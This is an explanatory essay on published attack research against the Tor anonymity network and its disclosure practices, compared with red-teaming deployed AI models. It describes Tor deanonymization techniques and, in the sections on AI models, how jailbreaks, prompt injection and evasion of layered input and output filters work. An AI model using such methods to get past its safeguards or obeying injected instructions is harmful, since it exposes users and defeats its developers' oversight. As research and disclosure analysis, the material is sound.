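# Outside attack research on Tor, and what its rules offer for testing deployed AI models

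## How Tor works, and what it means to attack Tor or an AI model

Tor is a free network that hides where its users are connecting from. Volunteers around the world run its servers, and the Tor Project, a nonprofit based in the United States, maintains the software. People use Tor to get around censorship, to pass documents to journalists, to keep advertisers from tracking them and, in some cases, to commit crimes. If Tor fails, a user can end up in prison or worse. Academic researchers still regularly publish attacks on Tor, and the Tor Project considers this legitimate as long as the researchers do not endanger users.

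Companies that offer AI models to the public must similarly decide what to allow. Outsiders look for ways around the models' safeguards, some at the company's invitation and some without it.

### One request through three relays

Suppose a reader opens a news site in Tor Browser, the Tor Project's web browser. The Tor software on her computer, called the client, already has a signed list of relays, the volunteer-run servers that pass on Tor traffic. It picks three and builds a path through them, called a circuit. Following the Tor Project's *Tor specifications*, the client agrees on separate encryption keys with each relay and wraps the request in one layer of encryption per relay. Each relay removes its layer and forwards the rest. The last one, called the exit relay, opens an ordinary connection to the news site. The page returns along the same circuit, with each relay adding a layer and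 the client removing all three.

Only the reader's own computer has both her internet address and the news site's. The operator of the first relay can see her address but not the site she wants. The operator of the middle relay can see only the two neighboring relays. The operator of the exit relay can see the site's address, and also the page if the site does not encrypt its connections, but not who is visiting. To the news site, the visit appears to come from the exit relay. Her internet provider can tell that she is using Tor but not which site she is visiting.

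According to the Tor Project's *Circuit Creation, Entry Guard Selection (1000 foot view)*, the client chooses relays at random, in proportion to their bandwidth. A fast relay therefore carries far more traffic than a slow one. An attacker's strength depends on the share of capacity the attacker controls, and even a large number of slow relays may add little to that share.

The client picks a small number of first relays, called entry guards, and keeps them for months instead of choosing a new one for every circuit. The reason is arithmetic, given below.

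Tor can also hide a website. An onion service is a site that people can reach only through Tor and whose location stays secret even from its visitors. The Tor Project gives the example of a newspaper that wants anonymous tips. The newspaper's server builds circuits to three relays, called introduction points, which accept messages on its behalf. It then signs a short document listing those relays and uploads it through Tor to a directory stored on other relays. A visitor who has the newspaper's onion address fetches the document, picks another relay as a meeting place, and tells the server about it through an introduction point. The server then builds its own circuit to the meeting place. The connection passes through six relays, three chosen by the visitor and three by the server, and neither party learns the other's internet address.

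### Who runs the network

Anyone can set up a relay, including hobbyists, universities and spies. Tor depends on this openness because its users need many independent operators, but it is also the easiest way for an attacker to get into the network.

The directory authorities, a few trusted servers whose addresses are built into the Tor software, decide which relays count. They vote every hour on a common list. The Tor Project's *Introducing Bastet, Our New Directory Authority* jokingly describes the people who run them as "super trusted we-know-you-and-have-had-many-beers-with-you Tor volunteers", which is a fair account of the vetting. On 17 October 2026, NothingToHide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health*, an outside monitoring page, showed nine voting authorities on networks in six countries. A relay needed five votes to be listed. The Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page for 13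 November shows eight authorities and 9,420 running relays on the list.

If clients did not all share one list of relays, an attacker could give a victim a list full of hostile ones. So control over the authorities matters more than control over any ordinary relay. Under the Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations*, the operators choose their own members, and only a small minority may work for the Tor Project or sit on its board, so that the organization itself cannot deanonymize users. (To deanonymize is to link a Tor user or an onion service to a real internet address.) The authorities can also remove relays. Sometimes a relay is plainly misbehaving, but often the operators have only hints and make what the same document calls "a judgment call" on whether the relay does more good than harm. To them, a researcher who quietly adds relays for an experiment looks much like an attacker.

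### Watching both ends

An attacker can defeat the three-relay design without breaking any encryption. Tor has to be fast enough for browsing, so relays forward data almost at once, and a burst of traffic that enters one end of a circuit leaves the other moments later with its pattern largely intact. Someone who watches both ends can match the two by timing and volume, which is called traffic confirmation. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's original developers, called preventing it in general "an open research problem" in *Tor security advisory*, published under his online name (arma, 2014).

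An attacker who runs 10% of the entry capacity and 10% of the exit capacity can watch both ends of 1% of circuits, if clients pick both relays afresh and independently for each circuit. One circuit in ten starts at a hostile entry relay, and one in ten of those also ends at a hostile exit, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In general, an attacker with a share c of the capacity at each end sees both ends of about c² of all circuits. Unequal shares multiply in the same way, so 20% of entry capacity and 5% of exit capacity also give 1%.

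A 1% risk per circuit adds up because a Tor client keeps building new circuits. According to the Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification*, the chance that the attacker has seen the user at least once after n circuits is 1 − (1 − c²)ⁿ. With c at 10%, the chance is 63% after 100 circuits and more than 99% after 500. The attacker eventually sees every user, and a single observation is enough to expose a whistleblower.

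Guards concentrate the risk on a minority of users. In November 2026, the network's setting was two guards per client. Against the same 10% attacker, a user has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance that both guards are honest. The attacker cannot catch these users in this way while they keep those guards. The other 19% are worse off than before. Most of them have one hostile guard, and if it carries half of their circuits, 5% of their circuits are exposed instead of 1%. Averaged over all users, the share of circuits exposed is still 1%. Dingledine (2011) wrote in *Better guard rotation parameters* that the risk for any given circuit stays the same while the cumulative risk "is capped".

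The cap rises each time a client changes guards. In the Tor Project's *Appendices* to the guard specification, the suggested lifetime is 120 days. As a rough illustration, a user who picks a new pair three times a year makes six draws. If each draw has a 10% chance of picking a hostile guard, the chance of at least one hostile guard is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Keeping guards for longer would lower that chance but put more and more users on the oldest guards, which is why Dingledine treated the lifetime as a trade-off for researchers to measure.

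All of this assumes an attacker who only watches. *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023) describes what happens when the attacker interferes. If a hostile guard and a hostile exit can detect that they are on the same circuit before the user has sent anything, they can kill every circuit they do not share. The client then retries until it selects both of them, and the user notices little beyond a higher rate of failed circuits. The attacker's share rises from c² to c, in this example from 1% to 10%. The c² figure is therefore a baseline for an undisturbed network, and much attack research consists of finding ways to disturb the network.

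A match between two ends can also be wrong. Perry gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of the traffic it is looking for and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of everything else. If one observation in 10,000 is the real target, only about 8.3% of the detector's alarms are correct, because innocent traffic is so much more common. The same detector is far more dangerous when the police already have five suspects. Anyone claiming that an attack "works" on Tor needs to say how many people the attacker had to choose among and what position in the network the attacker needed first.

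According to Perry, an attacker has one of three aims: to link a user or onion service to a network location, to link them to a particular activity, or to discover the relays they use as a step toward the other two. Perry cites a study of 136 court cases which found that users' own mistakes were the main cause of lost anonymity and that attacks on the protocol were exceptionally rare.

Researchers can try many attacks on a test network, which is a private or simulated copy of Tor with no real users. This is the first recommendation of the Tor Research Safety Board, a group of researchers that advises on planned Tor studies. But a copy may not behave like the live network, so results from the live network are more convincing. Testing there involves the traffic of people who never agreed to take part.

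### A deployed AI model and its safeguards

A deployed AI model is one that the public can already use, through an app or through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Most of the models relevant here are language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Many can also act, by browsing the web, running code or sending email. The company usually runs the model on servers it controls, so it can see every request and answer, whereas nobody can see all the traffic on Tor.

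When a user asks a well-protected service for instructions for making a nerve agent, an input filter checks the request first. This filter is often a smaller model that only classifies requests as acceptable or not. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because of its training. If it answers, an output filter checks the text and can cut it off partway. The company can also review the account's whole history, where a series of harmless-looking questions may together suggest a harmful purpose, and close the account. Services differ in how many of these layers they have, and they tend to reserve the strictest ones for the most dangerous subjects.

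The miss rates of two filters can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. In that case, if the input filter misses one dangerous request in ten and the output filter misses one dangerous answer in ten, one in a hundred should get past both. But an attacker works to make the misses coincide, for instance by finding a phrasing that disguises both the question and the answer. Perry's objection to the squared figure for Tor therefore applies to layered filters too, as does the arithmetic of false alarms. When dangerous requests are very rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter stops will be harmless ones from people such as chemistry students and novelists, and a company that tightens its filters will annoy more customers.

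A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, which makes it much more useful for a harmful project that raises dozens of questions. Models also vary their answers from one try to the next, so a jailbreak has a success rate, and a single success shows little about how reliable it is.

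In a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim, not the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. The result may be a misleading summary if the model can only chat, or theft if it can send messages or spend money.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and red-teamers of AI models look for more than jailbreaks and injections. Even without an attacker, a model may give dangerous medical advice or treat two groups of people differently. The word "flaw" covers any undesired behavior of an AI system, whether or not a security engineer would call it a vulnerability. A definition this broad is hard to apply, because people may disagree in good faith about whether an answer was a flaw, whereas a security team can usually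 confirm a break-in.

Testing Tor and testing an AI model endanger different people. Someone who runs hostile relays on the live Tor network handles other people's traffic from the start. Trying a jailbreak from a personal account doesn't directly affect other users, and the danger comes from what the model outputs and who else learns the method. A prompt injection test may or may not expose other people, depending on whose email the model is reading.

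Some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Testers can attack their own copy without asking permission or touching anyone else's data. But anyone running a copy can also leave out the filters, and no company monitors how they use it. That leaves the model's training as the only safeguard, and further training can weaken it. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can't recall the copies already downloaded.

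### What the finder does next

A researcher who finds a weakness can publish it at once, which warns users and pushes the maintainer to act quickly, but also informs attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maintainer first and publishes after an agreed delay. A fix for Tor protects people only after thousands of volunteers and millions of users have installed it, so the delay has to allow time for installation as well as for writing the fix. An AI company can change a filter on its own servers within hours, but retraining a model takes longer, and the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model whose maker hasn't been told.

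The researcher can also sell a working attack on Tor to a government agency or a broker, who may pay well because the maintainer does not know about it. Or the researcher can stay silent, out of fear of a lawsuit, because nobody answers the reports, or to keep the attack for later use. The method then stays out of circulation only until somebody else finds it.

Maintainers have two common ways to encourage researchers to cooperate with them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to buy reports of weaknesses within a stated scope, and AI companies now make such offers for jailbreaks. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Protection from bans matters a good deal to AI testers, because a company's monitoring may be unable to distinguish a careful researcher from a criminal, and losing the account ends the research. The promise binds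 only whoever makes it, so a prosecutor, or another company whose systems the test touched, can still take action against the researcher.

None of these offers stops a determined attacker, and neither does a ban on testing. But for people willing to follow rules, a maintainer can influence which systems they test, whose data they touch, whom they tell first and what they get for it. If the rules are too strict, the discoveries are left to people who will not share them, while rules that are too loose allow research meant to protect users to put them at risk. The owner of a live system therefore has to decide when to welcome attacks on it, and on what terms.

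## 2002 to 2013: Tor publishes its limits and answers the papers that attack it

Tor's developers invited attacks before the network had many users. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004) described the design when the network had 32 relays, 24 of them in the United States, and at times several hundred users. The designers wanted the protocol to be clear and flexible enough for other researchers to experiment on. They asked outsiders to review the specification, and they also wrote down which attacks would succeed.

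### What the designers conceded

Theoretical work on anonymity usually assumed an attacker who can watch the whole network. Dingledine and colleagues stated that Tor does not protect against such an attacker. They assumed one who sees only part of the traffic, but who can also run relays, break into some of the others, and delay or alter whatever passes through them. Even this weaker attacker can link a user to a destination if it happens to watch both ends of a circuit. The designers did not try to prevent this attack, called traffic confirmation. They aimed to prevent what they called traffic analysis, in which the attacker uses patterns in the traffic to work out where in the network to look. Tor would also not hide the fact that someone was using it, or remove identifying details that a browser sends to a website.

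The designers then went through 28 attacks one by one. They had a complete answer to some of them. For example, an attacker gains nothing by recording one side of a connection and replaying it, because Tor negotiates new keys each time. They had little answer to an attacker who matches timing at both ends, and wrote that Tor "only minimally hides such correlations". In website fingerprinting, the attacker records the traffic patterns of visits to known sites and compares a user's traffic with them. The designers thought this might work less well on Tor than on an earlier service, and offered some ideas for defenses. They had no defense against someone turning the directory operators against each other. Several of their answers relied on people. They expected the operators, who then approved every new relay by hand, to keep out most hostile relays, and they expected volunteers to put up with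 "some political heat".

By 2004, Tor's developers had published that an attacker who watches both ends of a circuit can match the traffic. To show them something new after that, a researcher had to get a similar result from a weaker position.

### Tracing a circuit from outside

Murdoch and Danezis (2005), in *Low-Cost Traffic Analysis of Tor*, did this with an attacker that the designers had explicitly allowed for. All traffic through a relay shares one processor and one internet connection, so a burst in one user's stream slightly slows everyone else's. Anyone can therefore estimate how busy a relay is by sending traffic through it and measuring the delay.

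In their attack, the victim visits a website that the attacker controls. The site sends data in bursts of 10 to 25 seconds, with pauses of 30 to 75 seconds in between. Meanwhile the attacker sends a small probe through a relay every 0.2 seconds. If the probes slow down whenever the site is sending, the relay is probably carrying the victim's traffic. Murdoch and Danezis scored each relay as

r = Σ S(t) · L′(t) / Σ S(t)

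Here S(t) is 1 while the site is sending and 0 otherwise, and L′(t) is the probe's delay at that moment divided by its average delay. The score is the average relative delay during the bursts. A score of 1 means that probes take as long as usual during the bursts, and 1.3 means that they take 30% longer.

*Low-Cost Traffic Analysis of Tor* tested its attack on the live network, which then had about 50 relays. The victim was the researchers' own program, so they traced nobody else. For each of 13 relays, they made one run with the victim's traffic passing through it and another with the traffic going elsewhere, and counted a success if the first run scored higher. They had 11 successes. Guessing would produce six or seven on average, and 11 or more only about 1% of the time, so the effect was almost certainly real. But a real attacker has the harder job of picking three relays out of 50, and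 must still watch or take over the first relay to learn the user's address. In a message to Tor's mailing list with the same title as the paper, Murdoch (2005) wrote that the method "isn't a full and general attack".

The attack was still awkward for Tor, because an ordinary user could now do part of what had seemed to require watching the whole network. Longer circuits wouldn't help, and could make one variant of the attack more effective. If two streams pass through the same three relays, they almost certainly come from the same user, since the chance of a coincidence in a network of N relays is about 1/N³, or 1 in 125,000 with 50 relays. Longer circuits make a coincidence even less likely. Murdoch and Danezis suggested either making all streams through a relay look alike, which would delay traffic, or stopping streams from affecting each other, which is very hard on shared hardware.

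The discussion took place in public. Murdoch posted the paper in March 2005, two months before the conference. In July, Vasserman, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked on the list whether relays could fix or randomize each stream's bandwidth (*Low-Cost Traffic Analysis of Tor*, 2005). In October, Murdoch released the attack code (*Software from "Low-Cost Traffic Analysis of Tor"*, 2005).

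Tor's lead developer helped to test the attack again a few years later. In *A Practical Congestion Attack on Tor Using Long Paths* (2009), Evans, Dingledine and Grothoff reported that Murdoch's code failed on the 2008 network. A relay that carried none of the test traffic scored 1.34, higher than the 0.53 scored by a relay that did carry it. Tor had grown to about 1,500 relays, and other people's traffic hid the signal. This was a fair rebuttal of the attack as published, although the attack failed because of Tor's growth rather than a better design.

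### Finding an onion service

An onion service is an easier target than someone browsing the web, because it builds a new circuit for every visit and an attacker can visit as often as needed.

The attack in *Locating Hidden Servers* (Øverlier and Syverson, 2006) needed only one relay and one client. Paul Syverson was also one of Tor's three designers. The client repeatedly requests a page from the onion service, closing the connection each time. The relay logs the timing and direction of all traffic passing through it and looks for the client's own traffic. Eventually the service picks that relay as the first in its circuit, and the attacker learns the service's internet address. The risk per circuit is roughly c instead of the usual c², because the attacker already controls one end of the connection. The attacker also decides how many circuits the service builds.

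They tried it on two onion services of their own, one in Europe and one in the United States, when Tor had about 250 relays. To attract more circuits, their relay reported a false uptime and the maximum bandwidth, which Tor had no reliable way to check. In four tests, they found the service's address after 3, 3, 15 and 28 minutes. During one 7.8-hour test, the client completed 676 circuits. The relay was part of 37 of them and sat next to the service in about 17, or one circuit in 40. At 87 circuits an hour, an attacker could expect to wait about half an hour to get that position.

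A match alone does not show whether the relay is first or second in the circuit. But Tor publishes its list of relays, so if the neighboring address is not on the list, it must belong to the service. This check can't identify a service that runs on a relay, though the service's address will still appear repeatedly. Øverlier and Syverson expected to see the service's address in a third of matches and saw it in about half or more. They traced the excess to Tor's software, which was having onion services use circuits prepared for web browsing. Those circuits nearly always ended at an exit relay. The attacker's relay was not an exit, so it was almost never third and had a better chance of being first. Tor's developers changed this too.

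The two researchers avoided publicly known onion services, partly for legal reasons, and delayed their announcement until Tor had countermeasures in place, which was in effect coordinated disclosure. On 12 January 2006, two days before the first scheduled talk, Dingledine published a security advisory under the name arma. He credited both researchers by name and told onion service operators that an attacker could find their service "in a matter of minutes to hours". Operators could install an experimental release that might have other bugs, shut down their service, possibly for several months, or pick half a dozen first relays by hand.

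The experimental release introduced entry guards. Matthew Wright and colleagues had already published the idea under the name "helper nodes", but Tor adopted it only in response to a working attack. In a later post on Tor's discussion list, *How easy are Tor hidden services to locate?*, the writer called the 2006 paper "the reason we implemented entry guards".

Guards made the attack far harder for someone who had only a relay, but they did not make onion services safe. Øverlier and Syverson repeated the attack on a service with three fixed guards, none of which they controlled. In four tests they found 37 matching circuits, all of which came from a guard. The attacker no longer learned the service's location, but learned the addresses of its guards within a few hours. A police force or an intelligence agency could then seize a guard or tap its connection. Øverlier and Syverson therefore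 also considered a second layer of guards to hide the first.

### Circuits that loop

A Tor relay doesn't know its position in a circuit, so in the early design it could not tell how long the circuit was. An attacker could build a circuit that passed through the same few relays dozens of times, and each byte sent through it would use dozens of bytes of the network's capacity. Dingledine and Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist, worked out a possible fix in 2004. *Avoiding infinite length circuits* (Dingledine, 2007) publicly described the weakness and the fix more than a year before Tor began to enforce a limit on circuit length. Dingledine presented the weakness mainly as a way to overload relays.

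Dingledine, Grothoff and Grothoff's student Evans then showed that an attacker could also use long circuits to trace people. The attack works when the victim's circuit ends at the attacker's exit relay. The exit relay inserts a short script into an unencrypted web page, and the script makes the victim's browser send a request every second. The attacker already knows the middle relay, because it connects directly to the exit, and wants to find the first. So the attacker builds a circuit of 24 hops that returns to one suspected relay at every third hop, and floods it with data, which passes through that relay eight times. If the victim's requests start arriving late and in clumps, that relay is probably the first one in the victim's circuit.

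The researchers tested 251 candidate relays on the live network, using their own browser as the victim. They gave each candidate a confidence value between 0 and 1 in every round and multiplied the values together, so a score could never rise. The correct relay stood at 0.999991 after 44 rounds, while the runner-up had dropped to 0.903 in three rounds. An attacker would have less time against a real victim, because Tor normally changes circuits every ten minutes and a single round took about that long. In many cases, however, the correct relay moved to the top of the ranking after about a minute of flooding.

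Evans and colleagues wrote that they did not try to deanonymize real users, in part to avoid ethical problems. But they reported that they sometimes knocked relays out "for a while" by sending them too much traffic. Other people's circuits ran through those relays, so research that protects users' identities can still break their connections.

Tor carries data in fixed-size packets called cells, and its defense was a new type, the "relay early" cell. A client has to use one whenever it extends a circuit by another relay, and relays close any circuit that carries more than eight of them. The developers settled on eight in July 2008, "for no terribly good reason". To build a much longer circuit, an attacker now has to put a relay of their own into it every eight hops.

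The change took years because old and new software had to work together. Relays first gained the ability to pass on the new cells, then clients began to send them. Mathewson (2011), in *Implement the last of proposal 110*, made relays reject extension requests in any other kind of cell, once the last versions that sent them were obsolete. By then, Dingledine's description had been public for four and a half years. The limit is incomplete because an attacker can leave Tor through an outside proxy, come back in and join several circuits together. Relays along a circuit can also tell the two kinds of cell apart, and attackers used this difference in 2014 to send each other signals about real users.

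### An attack Tor considered old

In February 2009, Xinwen Fu was about to speak at Black Hat DC, a security conference. *One Cell is Enough to Break Tor's Anonymity* (Fu and Ling, 2009) presented "a new class of attacks" in which a hostile first relay alters or duplicates a single cell. The cell then fails to decrypt properly at a hostile exit relay, and the attacker learns from the error that both relays are on the same circuit.

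The day before the talk, Tor's developers responded in a post on the Tor Project's blog, *One cell is enough to break Tor's anonymity*. They called the technique a tagging attack, traced it to a 1996 paper on onion routing, and quoted their own 2004 paper on why they had decided to accept it. Relays could check every cell for changes, but the checks would take up space in each cell, and an attacker at both ends could match the timing of the traffic anyway. They added that tagging usually breaks the connection, which somebody may notice. It also requires control of both relays, whereas an internet provider can match timing without running a relay.

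They then said the real disagreement was about how quickly and reliably timing works. They quoted one of the researchers behind *Locating Hidden Servers*, who had never seen a false match in thousands of circuits. The same researcher cited another group's false-positive rate of at most 0.0006 on a separate test deployment and called the problem "a nonissue", which was too strong. Øverlier and Syverson had compared their traffic with only a few hundred circuits at a time. At a rate of 0.0006, an attacker who compares one user's traffic with 10,000 circuits gets about six false matches along with the true one. A tag is more useful in that situation, and also to an attacker who wants to kill unshared circuits quickly, the tactic that Perry analyzed in 2023.

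The 2004 paper was not entirely clear on this point either. In the passage that the developers quoted, the designers accepted tagging by insiders, but in the list of attacks they wrote that integrity checks "prevent this attack". The checks happen at the ends of the circuit, so they keep garbled data from reaching a website, but a hostile exit relay does the checking itself and sees the failure. Someone who had read only the list could reasonably have thought that Fu's attack was new.

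Still, the developers said in their reply to Fu that they would try harder to stop tagging if somebody showed that it was much more effective than timing, or found a way to make tagging harder with little overhead. They also advised the conference's organizers to look at two other attack papers instead. OSV's *CVE-2009-0654* (2009), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the attack along with Tor's objection that it is not significant.

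### What attackers got for publishing

Most of these attackers were academics, who could build careers on attacking Tor. The Tor Project wrote in a 2016 blog post, *Tor at the Heart*, that researchers chose Tor because its code and specifications were open, they could set up private networks for testing, and hundreds of thousands of people depended on it every day. A successful attack on a system like that makes a better paper than an attack on a theoretical design. Funding came from outside Tor, for example from the Dutch NLnet Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, which supported the work on long circuits.

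Tor's developers also helped attack papers find readers. Since 2003, Dingledine and Nick Mathewson had kept an online reading list called the anonymity bibliography. Dingledine (2006), in *add hidden-service oakland paper*, added Øverlier and Syverson's paper himself in May of that year. Researchers also met every year at what became the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, which began as a workshop in 2000. According to the Tor Project, the symposium's organizers included Danezis, Murdoch, Syverson and Wright, who were all also active in the Tor community. The Tor Project also came to hold the symposium's bank accounts. This was convenient, but it put the people whose system was under attack close to those who judged the attacks.

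Some researchers who had attacked Tor later worked with the project. By 2010 Murdoch was presenting work under the Tor Project's name. Nick Hopper led a 2007 study of an attack that built on Murdoch's, and his co-authors included Vasserman, the student who had asked about a defense in 2005. Hopper later shared a National Science Foundation grant with Tor on measuring the network without harming privacy. Wright's group was about to start a joint project on website fingerprinting when the 2016 post appeared.

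These are the people who stayed, and nobody knows how many others lost interest or sold what they found. The arrangement also depended on Tor having staff to read papers and answer researchers. The Tor Project admitted in the same post that "precious few people" on its side were keeping up with the collaborations.

### Recording real users

In all three attack studies, the researchers could play the victim themselves, but they couldn't do that to study how other people use Tor. In 2008, Damon McCoy and colleagues at the University of Colorado published *Shining Light in Dark Places*, for which they had run a relay on the live network and recorded traffic passing through it. They wanted to understand how people used Tor, not to expose anyone. But the users had chosen Tor to avoid being watched and had not agreed to take part. Any such recording could also leak or be subpoenaed.

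Loesing, Murdoch and Dingledine (2010), in *A Case Study on Measuring Statistical Data in the Tor Anonymity Network*, discussed the problem at a workshop on research ethics. They said such studies may have broken wiretapping laws, foreign laws or California's rule that both parties must consent. Until then, Tor's usual advice had been "Don't do that! You might get it wrong". They thought this had backfired, because "the only people writing the papers were the ones doing it wrong". Tor also needed figures because its funders wanted to see growth in particular countries, proof that the network was getting faster, and a quick response when a government blocked it. So the developers began to explain how to measure safely.

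They proposed three guidelines: collecting only the data needed, aggregating it at the source, and publishing both the method and the results. For instance, a relay sees the addresses of people who connect to it. To count users by country, it converts each address into a country as soon as possible and never writes the address to disk. It reports only 24-hour totals, rounded up. In a sample from August 2009, one relay reported 4,136 addresses from the United States and 3,744 from Germany. All the country figures in the sample are multiples of eight, so a country with one user would look the same as a country with eight. For traffic leaving the network, relays count bytes by port, a number that roughly indicates the type of service, and group little-used ports together. They do not record which sites people visit or what they read there.

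Figures like these let the developers follow changes in Iran and China without keeping a list of users. But a total for web traffic doesn't show which languages people read in or whether they check a site's encryption, both of which researchers had wanted to know. The Tor Project's later written guidelines, *Ethical Tor research*, also emphasize collecting as little data as possible.

In *Enforced Community Standards for Research on Users of the Tor Anonymity Network* (2011), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian proposed a few firm limits and hoped that the committees that select conference papers would adopt and enforce them. This could work on academics, who needed those committees to accept their papers. But a committee sees a study only after the researchers have collected the data, and it has no power over people who never submit a paper.

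## 2014 and 2015: one attack tested in the laboratory and one run on real users

Under Soghoian's proposal, researchers would still have judged for themselves, before any committee saw their work, whether an experiment was suitable for the live network. Two groups whose work became public in 2014 had judged this very differently. Rob Jansen of the US Naval Research Laboratory and three colleagues crashed relays in a simulator and gave Tor's developers a year's notice before presenting the attack. Researchers at an institute of Carnegie Mellon University ran their attack on Tor's actual users for up to five months and gave the developers a few hints about it.

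### Crashing relays in a simulator

*The Sniper Attack* (Jansen, Tschorsch and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack that fills a relay's memory until its Tor software crashes. A relay may not drop data, so it stores whatever the next computer in line hasn't accepted yet. To keep this backlog small, Tor lets the sending end of a circuit get at most 1,000 cells, or about 500 KiB, ahead of the receiving end, which sends an acknowledgment after every 100 cells. Tor didn't verify these acknowledgments, so an attacker could start a large download through a chosen relay, stop accepting the data, and keep acknowledging cells that had never arrived. The backlog would then grow until the relay's operating system shut Tor down.

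Jansen and his colleagues first tried the attack on a minimal private network in their lab, then in Shadow, a simulator that runs the real Tor software over an imitation of the internet. The simulated network had 4 directory authorities, 400 relays, 500 file servers and 2,800 clients, and ran on one machine, using about 60 GiB of memory. Each run lasted an hour of simulated time, half for the network to settle and half for the attack. They attacked 50 relays twice each, once directly and once through a second Tor circuit that hid the attacker. In the median direct attack, the relay's memory filled at 903 KiB per second while the attacker uploaded 46 KiB per second, and hiding the attacker behind the second circuit made little difference.

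From these rates they estimated that an attacker who targeted the live network's 20 most-used exit relays one at a time could crash them all in 29 minutes if each had 1 GiB of memory, or in 3 hours and 50 minutes if each had 8 GiB. About 35% of circuits would fail.

The 29-minute estimate is the least certain number in the study. The fastest rate in the simulator was 2,187 KiB per second, at which 1 GiB takes eight minutes to fill and 20 relays take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The 29 minutes comes from fitting a straight line between a relay's bandwidth weight and how quickly its memory filled, then extending the line well past the measured rates. Relay operators also don't publish how much memory their relays have. An attack on the live network could have resolved both uncertainties, but it would have broken about a third of all circuits, and even 2 hours and 40 minutes was fast enough to justify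 a fix.

Crashing relays could also expose an onion service. The attacker connects to the service repeatedly to learn which guards it uses, crashes them so that it has to pick new ones, and repeats this until the service picks a relay the attacker runs. A service with three guards, each kept for 30 to 60 days, would normally draw a new guard about every 15 days. If the attacker ran a very fast relay with a 5.4% chance of selection at each draw, the service would take 18 or 19 draws on average (1/0.054), or about nine months, to choose it. In 10,000 attacks simulated by Jansen and colleagues, crashing the guards cut the average to 4.1 hours if all relays had 1 GiB of memory, and 30.4 hours if they had 8 GiB. With a slower relay, the averages were 45.5 and 278 hours.

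Even this study relied on one live experiment, because the technique for recognizing a service's guards came from Biryukov and colleagues, who had tried it on the real network and seen no false identifications.

### A year to fix it

Jansen's group told the Tor Project about the attack in February 2013. The developers first capped the data that a relay would store for any one circuit, but there were ways to push an honest user's circuit over the cap. They then replaced the cap with a rule that closes the circuits using the most memory when a relay runs short, as they explained in the Tor Project's *Tor 0.2.4.14-alpha is out*. The Tor Project's *Forward-port the 0.2.4.14-alpha changelog* (2013) gives the release date as 18 June 2013.

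The researchers also saw a problem with closing the largest circuits. An attacker could open many circuits with short backlogs to bring a relay close to its limit, and the next honest user whose backlog briefly grew long would lose their circuit. They recommended closing the circuit whose data had waited longest, because an attacker can keep data fresh only by accepting it, which uses bandwidth. In the paper, they considered Tor safe from the June release onward. In *New Tor Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2014), a post on the Tor Project's blog, Jansen named a later version, 0.2.4.18-rc, probably because the developers had kept improving the rule.

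Mathewson (2014) told Tor's developer list on 9 January, in a post titled *"Sniper attack" paper*, that the memory attack was fixed "thanks to advice from the paper's authors". Jansen's group was due to present the paper on 25 February. Mathewson also listed problems that remained unsolved. An attacker could still waste a relay's bandwidth with few resources, and any visitor could still make an onion service build new circuits.

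### A signal inside onion service lookups

By the day of that talk, the relays for the other attack had been on the network for almost four weeks. The people behind them worked at CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center sponsored by the US Defense Department. CERT was founded after the Morris worm, an early internet attack, to pass reports of vulnerabilities to the companies that could fix them.

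In Tor's advisory of 30 July 2014, Dingledine (signing as arma) counted about 115 fast non-exit relays that had joined on 30 January and together held about 6.4% of guard capacity. Their addresses were all in two large blocks. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (Winter, Ensafi and colleagues, 2016) notes that Tor clients never put two relays from the same block of that size in one circuit. Using a second block may therefore have let the attackers hold both ends of a circuit. The relays ran steadily enough for the directory authorities to approve them both as entry guards and as onion service directories, which store the documents that visitors need to reach a service.

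The attack started when a client asked one of these directories for an onion service's document. The attackers then knew which service somebody wanted, but not who was asking. Their relay sent the service's name back along the circuit as a pattern of ordinary cells and "relay early" cells, which Tor had introduced to prevent overlong circuits. Tor limited how many relay early cells could travel away from the client, but not how many could travel toward it. Since no one else sent them toward the client, the pattern was easy to spot. If the attackers also ran the client's guard, they could read the name there and match it to the client's internet address.

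The same attack could work against the operator of an onion service, whose server uploads the document, and would show the attackers where the service was. For a visitor, they learned only that someone at a given address had looked up a given service, not whether that person opened the site or what they read.

The attackers put their signal in the cell headers and left the encrypted contents unchanged, unlike in Fu's 2009 tagging attack. Using the headers let them send the signal toward the user. arma called this "pretty neat from a research perspective", but added that simply comparing traffic patterns at both ends would probably have worked too.

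### Who was exposed

Tor clients then used three guards. The chance that a client choosing three at random, in proportion to capacity, drew at least one of the attackers' relays was

1 − (1 − 0.064)³ = 1 − 0.936³ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. This is before any rotation. A client that stayed in use for the whole five months would have replaced each of its guards about three times. Together with the original three, that makes twelve draws and a chance of about 55%. That is a rough upper figure, because the relays had to run for a while before they qualified as guards.

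The attack could expose someone only if they looked up an onion service through a hostile guard while one of the attackers' relays was a directory for that service. The directories for each service changed regularly, and regular visitors had to look it up repeatedly, so their chance of being exposed grew over time. Tor advised anyone who had run or visited an onion service between early February and 4 July to assume they were affected.

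Dingledine called the method "irresponsible" even if it was research, because the attackers encoded the name of the service in the signal. They could have gotten the same results by sending a random number and keeping a private list of which number stood for which service. Encryption between relays hid the signal from most outsiders, but any relay on the circuit could read it. The attackers also couldn't tell from the directory relay who ran the client's guard, so they sent the signal every time. Because they controlled only 6.4% of guard capacity, roughly 94 of every 100 signals went to a guard run by somebody else. Any guard operator who noticed the pattern could learn a user's address and the name of the onion service the user had looked up.

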